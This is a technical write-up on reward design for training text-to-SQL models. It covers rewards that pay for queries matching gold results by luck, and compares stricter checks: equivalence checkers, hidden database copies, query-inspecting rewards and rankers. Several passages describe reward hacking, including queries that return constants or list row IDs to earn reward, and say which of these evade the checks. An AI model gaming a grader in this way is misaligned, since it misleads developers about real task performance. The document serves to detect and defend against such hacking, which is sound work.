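Zhu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can learn from false rewards. A model trained on BIRD's uncorrected gold queries, which often omit a necessary `DISTINCT`, used the keyword correctly in only 5 of 30 test problems that required it.

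The evidence is weaker that false rewards also teach models to ignore the notes that come with BIRD questions. Zhu and colleagues examined 33 validation failures of a model trained with the ordinary reward and attributed eight to ignoring the notes. In one, the notes defined "sodium-free" as a sodium value of 0, but the model's query accepted any value below 5. Both conditions return the same recipes, and so earn the same reward, if no recipe in the data has a value in between. But they don't report how often the model ignored the notes before training, so the reward may have taught the habit or only failed to correct it.

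## Making the reward stricter

A developer who adds a stricter check must also choose how much reward a query loses for failing it. Zhu and colleagues take away a fifth of the reward if a query returns the right result but an equivalence checker shows that it is not equivalent to the reference query. Rai and colleagues run the query on altered copies of the database and take away half or all of the reward if it fails. Both groups have trained models with these penalties.

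### A small penalty from an equivalence checker

Zhu and colleagues call their reward ReViSQL-BIRD. A program first compares the two results on the training database. If they match, VeriEQL searches for a small database on which the queries return different results. The reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the results differ,}\\ 1-\beta & \text{if they match but VeriEQL refutes equivalence,}\\ 1 & \text{if they match and VeriEQL confirms equivalence or gives no verdict,}\end{cases}$$

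with $\beta = 0.2$, so a refuted query earns 0.8. VeriEQL gives no verdict if it runs out of time or doesn't support the SQL in the query.

The group of eight rollouts in the previous section had four correct queries, two lucky ones and two wrong ones. If VeriEQL refutes only the two lucky queries, the rewards have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The last column shows the advantages if the two wrong queries had been correct.

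| Query | Reward | Advantage with 4 correct, 2 lucky, 2 wrong | Advantage with 6 correct, 2 lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.73 | +0.58 |
| Lucky | 0.8 | +0.24 | −1.73 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.70 | |

In the mixed group, the penalty cuts the lucky queries' advantage from 0.58 to 0.24, but training still makes them more likely. In the group without wrong queries, their advantage is −1.73, the same as if their reward were 0. When the penalty is the only difference between the rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its size.

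A lucky query gains whenever its reward is above the group's mean. With $c$ correct and $w$ wrong queries in the group, this works out to

$$\frac{w}{c} > \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

Whether lucky queries get a positive advantage does not depend on how many there are. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.2$, they get one if there is more than one wrong query for every four correct ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, they get one if there are more wrong queries than correct ones, and with $\beta = 1$ they never do. A mild penalty therefore discourages lucky queries mainly on questions that the model usually gets right. On a hard question with 15 wrong queries and one lucky one, the lucky query gets an advantage of 3.87 with or without the mild penalty.

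These figures use GRPO's formula, but Zhu and colleagues train with CISPO, a related method that clips updates differently. They give the GRPO formula as background but don't say whether their own run divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, the signs stay the same but a small penalty isn't scaled up, and the lucky queries get +0.10 in the mixed group and −0.15 in the other.

Zhu and colleagues chose a mild penalty, which helps because VeriEQL sometimes refutes a correct query, for instance by using a database that the tables' keys forbid. With a reward of 0.8, such a query still scores far above a wrong one. They give a weaker reason for their choice, which is that VeriEQL can time out or meet SQL it doesn't support. Their formula gives full reward in both cases, so the size of the penalty makes no difference there.

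This protection is incomplete. If all eight queries in a group are correct and VeriEQL wrongly refutes two, GRPO gives those two an advantage of −1.73, the same as if their reward were 0. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation keeps a mild penalty mild in such groups.

### What the ReViSQL-BIRD ablation measured

ReViSQL-BIRD also penalises the model for ignoring the notes that come with BIRD questions. The model has to write down what each note requires of the query by its second turn, and check the query against each note when submitting it. Leaving out either step reduces the reward by 0.1, though the rule is more lenient when the model answers on its first turn.

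A program checks the model's text for the required headings but doesn't judge the content under them. A correct query that skips both steps earns 0.8, the same as a refuted query that includes both.

Zhu and colleagues tested several versions of Kimi-K2.6 on 498 BIRD questions, first with corrected gold queries and then with corrected questions and notes as well. Some of the scores in the table are reconstructed from the differences they report.

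| Version | Gold queries corrected | Questions and notes corrected too |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.3% | 84.9% |
| ReViSQL-BIRD reward, original BIRD training data | 74.3% | 79.9% |
| Matching results only, corrected training data | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| ReViSQL-BIRD reward, corrected training data | 91.4% | 93.8% |

On the corrected training data, the new reward added 2.8 and 3.8 points, or 14 and 19 questions. Replacing the original training data with the corrected data, while keeping the same reward, added more: 17.1 and 13.9 points. Training on the original data with the ReViSQL-BIRD reward left the model worse than before training, so a stricter check can't make up for faulty gold queries.

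The equivalence checker's own contribution is unknown. The version with the new reward combined the checker with a different prompt and penalties for ignoring notes, and Zhu and colleagues didn't test the three separately on the benchmarks.

Much of the gain may come from following the notes more often. Ignoring them caused 8 of the 33 validation failures mentioned in the previous section, but only 1 of 23 after Zhu and colleagues added the penalties. If both counts cover the same questions, ignored notes account for seven of the ten failures that disappeared.

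The benchmark is also poorly suited to measuring the checker's effect. It scores queries by execution accuracy on one database, so replacing an incorrect query that happens to return the right result with a correct one doesn't change the score on that question. The score rises only if the model also stops making the same mistake on questions where it changes the result. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether VeriEQL refuted fewer queries after training with the new reward, which would have been a more direct test.

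They read the trained model's 64 remaining failures across the two sets of questions and judged 20 to be the model's own mistakes. In 12 of those, it had left out a filter that the schema required, such as one that excludes rows without a school name. A query with a missing filter often still returns the right result on a single database, so undeserved rewards may have contributed to these omissions, but the counts alone aren't enough to establish that.

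### Hidden copies of the database

Rai and colleagues use two kinds of altered copy. An answer-changing copy gives the question a new correct answer, for example because it contains new customers or lacks 30% of the old ones. It exposes constants and most queries that list IDs. An answer-preserving copy keeps the old answer but adds rows that a particular bug would handle wrongly:

| Rows added or changed | Bug they expose |
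|---|---|
| A second order for an existing customer | Counting orders instead of customers |
| Customers without orders | Counting customers who never bought anything |
| Cancelled orders | A missing status filter |
| Refunds on shipped orders | Ignoring refunds |
| Payments split into two instalments | A join that multiplies rows |
| An invoice correction with a matching payment | Ignoring adjustments |

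The program that makes the database copies follows the shop's business rules, so an invoice correction comes with the payment that settles it. Rai and colleagues also wrote a Python version of each gold query and kept a question only if the SQL and Python versions gave the same result on every database.

Let $C_k$ be 1 if the model's query matches the gold query on database $k$ and 0 otherwise, where database 0 is the original and databases 1 to $K$ are the copies. The strict form of the reward requires every result to match, while the mean form pays for the share of copies matched:

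$$R_{\text{strict}} = C_0\,C_1\cdots C_K, \qquad R_{\text{mean}} = C_0\,\frac{C_1+\dots+C_K}{K}.$$

The correct answer to the retailer's question about how many customers in Leeds made a completed purchase in 2025 was 3. Suppose one copy of the database also contains a completed order from a new customer, Ines, and another copy contains a cancelled order from a new customer, Grace. Bold numbers differ from the gold result.

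| Query | Original | With Ines | With Grace | Strict form | Mean form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No status filter | 3 | 4 | **4** | 0 | 0.5 |
| `SELECT 3` | 3 | **3** | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lists order IDs 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Counts orders | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No year filter | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last two queries still earn full reward because neither copy adds a repeat buyer or a Leeds customer from another year.

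With two copies, the mean form acts like a penalty of $\beta = 0.5$ on a query that fails one of them. In the mixed group of eight, two such queries each get an advantage of −0.30, compared with +0.24 under ReViSQL-BIRD and −1 under the strict form.

### What the copies catch and miss

Before training, Rai and colleagues tested the strict form on 1,814 buggy queries and 2,839 deliberate hacks. Each hack returned a constant, nothing, or the IDs of the right rows. On the original database, every hack that returned a constant or IDs earned the reward, but none that returned nothing did.

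| Databases used for grading | Buggy queries paid in full | Hacks paid in full |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 29.5% | 54.1% |
| Original plus one random copy of each kind | 16.8% | 1.9% |
| Original plus copies chosen to catch the known bugs | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Original plus copies made without regard to bug types | 17.2% | 2.3% |

None of the versions rejected any of the correct queries (2,847 in the first three rows and 3,017 in the last). Rai and colleagues had screened these queries for agreement with the gold queries, so the result shows that the copies themselves do no harm, but it doesn't test the effect of faulty gold queries or ambiguous questions.

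The 1.5% is too optimistic an estimate for new bugs, because Rai and colleagues chose those copies using the same bugs they then tested. The 17.2% is more informative because it comes from copies that resample, duplicate and relabel rows without targeting a particular bug. These copies catch almost as many buggy queries as random copies from the targeted generator, so a developer can get most of the benefit without a complete list of likely bugs.

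The random copies cut the share of paid buggy queries by 43%, short of the 50% that Rai and colleagues had set as a target beforehand. How much they help depends on the bug:

| Bug | Original only | With random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out invoice adjustments | 69.3% | 36.0% |
| Leaves out refunds | 54.5% | 37.7% |
| Counts customers without orders | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Has no status filter | 39.7% | 25.6% |
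| Multiplies rows in a join | 30.3% | 20.2% |
| Counts orders instead of customers | 24.6% | 10.4% |
| Counts rows | 8.6% | 1.1% |

Each question got only one answer-preserving copy, and a bug survives if the copy contains the wrong kind of row.

No constant passed, and all the hacks that still passed were lists of IDs, 54 of the 235 in the test. They passed because their answer-changing copies didn't change which IDs qualified. For example, if a copy changes only an order's amount, a query that adds up the listed orders still returns the correct total. An answer-changing copy should therefore also change which rows qualify.

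### Training with hidden copies

Rai and colleagues then fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a language model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 353 scripted examples. They trained two versions of the fine-tuned model, one with the single-database reward and one with the mean form, using the same 445 questions and settings. Each version ran for 60 steps of GRPO, with four questions per step and six rollouts per question. They repeated the comparison with three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and the other random choices in training.

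The models were tested on 331 questions from new templates. An attempt counted as verified if it matched the gold query on the original database and on four new copies. The last column compares test-suite accuracy on Spider. Differences are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Seed | Verified, single-database reward | Verified, hidden copies | Difference in points | Difference on Spider in points |
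|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% | +1.2 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% | −7.2 | +3.3 |
| All | 11.7% | 8.4% | −3.2 | +1.6 |

The stricter reward did worse overall on the retail questions, where it never beat the fine-tuned model's 9.4%, and slightly better on Spider. Running only seed 1 would have led to the opposite conclusions.

Resampling the questions gives a 95% interval of −4.7 to −1.8 points for the retail difference, which excludes zero. Treating the three seeds as three observations widens the interval to −13.7 to +7.3. The wider interval is the relevant one for a developer choosing a reward, because a new training run will have a new seed. On Spider, the interval across seeds is −3.2 to +6.4.

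Much of the difference on Spider arises because training with the single-database reward made the model worse. The fine-tuned model scored 29.1% before further training, and the average afterward was 27.8% with the single-database reward and 29.3% with hidden copies.

The hidden copies don't seem to have made lucky queries less common on the retail questions either. Before reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that passed on the original database was 5.1 percentage points higher than the share that passed on all five. With seed 0, the gap was still 5.1 points after training on the single database and 5.0 after training with the copies.

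Rai and colleagues think the two rewards were too similar to make a difference. The rewards differed on only about 5% to 7% of the rollouts, or one or two of the 24 in each step and roughly 70 to 100 in a whole run. In the mean form, a query that failed on one of two copies also still received half the reward.

This explains why the stricter reward didn't help, but not why its average was lower. The lower average may be due to chance, since runs with the same single-database reward ranged from 7.6% to 14.7%. The differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so a study would need about 35 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. Each pair cost roughly $5, so such a study would cost less than $200.

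The explanation also fits poorly with a second comparison, in which Rai and colleagues used the strict form on 36 hard questions. The two rewards disagreed on more than half the rollouts, yet verified accuracy ended at 6.3% with the copies and 7.1% without them, both below the fine-tuned model. Many groups contained no correct query for the strict reward to reinforce. The comparison used one seed, and 36 questions may be too few to learn from.

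In the previous section's experiment with planted answers, verified accuracy rose from 8.1% to 15.4% with the single-database reward and to 12.9% with the strict one. It was higher with the single-database reward in four of the five pairs of reinforcement learning runs, a split that chance could easily produce.

A stronger model might respond differently to a stricter reward. The model trained here solves about a tenth of the test questions, so it has more basic problems than false-positive rewards. Command A, a much larger model from Cohere, gave verified answers to 81.0% of the same questions without any of this training.

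### Rewards that inspect the query

Another approach is to look at the query itself, which can differ from the gold query even when the results match. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-SQL*, add several partial rewards to the execution check:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| The result matches the gold result | 3 |
| A language model judges the query | 2 |
| The query runs | 1 |
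| It uses the same tables and columns as the gold query | 1 |
| It shares pairs of neighbouring words with the gold query | 1 |
| The answer has the required format | 1 |

The language-model judge could in principle detect a query that matches the reference result by luck, but Pourreza and colleagues run it only on queries whose results don't match. They use it to tell better failures from worse ones.

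The remaining parts can even favour a lucky query over a correct one. In the bookshop, the lucky answer to the question about Ana Ruiz averaged the prices of single items. Here is a correct answer that differs from the gold query in wording:

```sql
SELECT SUM(items.price) * 1.0 / COUNT(DISTINCT orders.order_id)
FROM orders
JOIN items ON items.order_id = orders.order_id
WHERE orders.customer = 'Ana Ruiz'
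```

Both queries return 15, run without error and use the same tables and columns as the gold query, so their scores differ only because of the word pairs each shares with it. If the queries are split at spaces, the lucky query shares 12 of 24 distinct pairs with the gold query and the correct one shares 12 of 29. With the published weights, the lucky query earns 6.50 points and the correct one earns 6.41.

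On BIRD, a seven-billion-parameter model reached 64.0% execution accuracy when trained with the full set of rewards and 62.3% when trained on the execution check alone. Execution accuracy counts a wrong query as correct if it happens to return the right result, so we can't tell from these scores whether the number of such queries changed.

Rai and colleagues audited partial-credit rewards but didn't train with them. Under these rewards, buggy queries earned 0.65 to 0.66 on average, compared with 0.30 under the single-database reward. Lucky queries already earn full reward, so partial credit doesn't separate them from correct ones. The increase comes from buggy queries with the wrong result, which must have received about half the full reward on average.

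*Graph-Reward-SQL* (Weng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the execution check. A program converts the generated query and the reference query into trees of operations, such as filters and joins, and a small neural network estimates how far apart the two trees are in meaning. The reward is 1 minus this distance, or 0 if the distance is above 1. The network doesn't use the query results, so results that match by coincidence can't raise the reward.

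Weng and colleagues trained the network on more than 20,000 query pairs labeled as equivalent or not. They added 1,094 pairs that differ in one comparison operator, such as `>` and `>=`, after finding that an earlier network made mistakes of this kind. They then compared the network's score with an execution-based reward on pairs with human-checked labels. They measured both by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that an equivalent pair scores higher than a non-equivalent one, counting ties as half.

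| Reward | AUC, Spider pairs | AUC, BIRD pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of syntax trees | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Execution on the database | 96.4% | 92.7% |
| Neural network | 97.6% | 94.1% |

The syntax comparison does worst partly because it gives low scores to equivalent queries with a different structure. The neural network reduces this problem, but AUC doesn't show how many of its remaining errors are wrong queries with high scores and how many are correct queries with low scores.

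Training on Spider with the network's score instead of the execution-based reward also slightly improved results on Spider's test suite. A model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 67.7% instead of 65.3%, and one with 6.7 billion scored 72.4% instead of 71.7%. On BIRD, where Weng and colleagues had only the original databases, both models did worse with the network's score, by 1.1 and 0.5 points.

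The Spider result is encouraging because the test suite can detect many lucky queries. But the network was also trained on Spider queries, and a model could learn to write queries that the network wrongly scores as equivalent. Combining execution with a rule-based comparison of the trees worked better still for the smaller model, which scored 68.3% on Spider and 18.8% on BIRD, compared with 65.3% and 17.2% for execution alone. With this combined reward, a lucky query has to resemble the gold query in structure as well as match its result.

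*Reward Blindness* offers a theory of which errors a reward can remove. For a reward $R$ and a type of error $e$, it defines the reward's sensitivity as

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ present}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid e \text{ absent}]\,\big|.$$

If the reward's sensitivity to an error is zero, queries with and without the error receive the same advantage on average, so training does not systematically discourage the error. In a simulation without a language model, join errors that never changed the result stayed at 20% after 2,000 steps of training with an execution reward.

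An execution reward encourages lucky queries, which return the right result by chance, in any group that also contains queries with wrong results. The theory also counts needless joins as errors, even if they would not change the result on any database. Penalising these joins may make queries faster, but it takes reward away from correct queries.

*Reward Blindness* proposes adding terms to the reward based on 14 error detectors, nine of which need only the database. These nine find 45.5% to 59.6% of the semantic errors made by four existing systems. In a simulation where 30% of join errors changed the query result, the error rate after 500 steps was 5.4% with the execution reward alone, 3.3% with noisy detectors added, and 2.1% with perfect ones.

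Individual detectors are often wrong. For one system, fewer than half the queries flagged for an unnecessarily complex join were incorrect. At least half the total weight therefore stays on the execution check, so that a correct query never scores below one with the wrong result. The same is true of an incorrect query that returns the right result by chance.

### Choosing among finished queries

Some systems try to remove lucky queries after training, when they choose which query to return. *R3-SQL* (Han, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) generates 32 queries per question and groups them by result. Two trained rankers help pick the best group, and the system returns the query from that group that one of the rankers scored highest.

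A query that returns the right result by luck is in the same group as the correct queries. Han and colleagues argue that the ranker filters out these "lucky guesses" because it compares each query with the meaning of the question. They don't measure whether it does, and their execution accuracy of 75.0% on BIRD can't show it, because every query in a group gets the same score.

Two examples in the paper's appendix give reason for doubt. One question asks how many molecules of a certain kind contain chlorine. The ranker scored a query that counts chlorine atoms highest, above the correct query, which counts distinct molecules. The first query returned 201 and the second 71, so they fell into different groups and the other ranker could correct the mistake. If every such molecule had only one chlorine atom, both queries would have been in the same group and the system would have returned the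 wrong one.

This kind of selection doesn't reject correct results, since every query in the chosen group returns the same result. It also leaves the training reward unchanged. Running the candidates on more databases before choosing would separate some correct queries from those that return the right result by luck. But when Rai and colleagues took a majority vote among eight attempts, comparing results on five databases worked no better than comparing them on one.

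### Setting up a stricter reward

The best check depends mostly on how many schemas the training data cover. With one or a few schemas, a developer can write a generator that follows the business rules, so hidden copies work best. With dozens of schemas, an equivalence checker takes less work because it can read the keys and other constraints from each schema. A test suite can cover queries that the checker doesn't support. In either case, the developer should correct the gold queries first.

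| Check | Reported computing cost | Risk for correct queries |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden copies | About 1 millisecond of CPU time per rollout, on databases with 50 customers | None rejected in the audit, but faulty gold queries would cause rejections |
| VeriEQL | Up to 30 seconds per matching rollout | Refutes some correct queries, at an unknown rate |
| Neural network of Weng and colleagues | 0.02 seconds per query, against 1.1 seconds for execution in the same test | Can give low scores to correct queries, at an unknown rate |
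| Nine database detectors | About 0.03 seconds per query | For some detectors, more than half the alarms are false |
| Rankers of Han and colleagues | 1.6 seconds per question on eight GPUs, each time the system answers | None directly, but they can choose a lucky query over a correct one |

According to Thinking Machines, VeriEQL accounted for less than 0.1% of the cost of training ReViSQL, because CPU time is cheap compared with running a large model. The checks can still delay training, however. With 64 questions per training step and 16 rollouts per question, they could take up to 8.5 CPU-hours per step, so they need to run in parallel.

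How strict the penalty should be depends on how often the check rejects correct queries, which the developer can estimate well enough by reading about a hundred rejected queries. If nearly all of them are wrong, the strict penalty is better because it never gives a lucky query a positive advantage. If many are correct, the developer should first improve the check, for example by supplying the keys and running each counterexample in the real database engine, and then use a mild penalty if errors remain.

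It is worth running the stricter check during training even if it doesn't affect the reward. Rai and colleagues recommend tracking how often the two rewards disagree. The log should also include a few other figures:

| What to log | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of matching rollouts that fail the stricter check, separately for easy and hard questions | A rise suggests that lucky habits are spreading |
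| Groups in which the stricter check changes the advantages | If there are few, a stricter reward will make little difference |
| Groups with no query that passes the stricter check | The strict form teaches nothing on these questions |
| Share of queries without a verdict, and the reason | A rise could mean that the model is moving toward SQL that the checker can't test |
| Queries that return constants or list IDs | The model may be copying answers from the database |
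| A sample of matching queries that failed, with the database that exposed each | Shows whether the model, the gold query or the altered data is at fault |

Comparing two rewards requires training runs with several random seeds for each. As with a test suite, the final evaluation needs databases not used in training, ideally ones made by a different generator.
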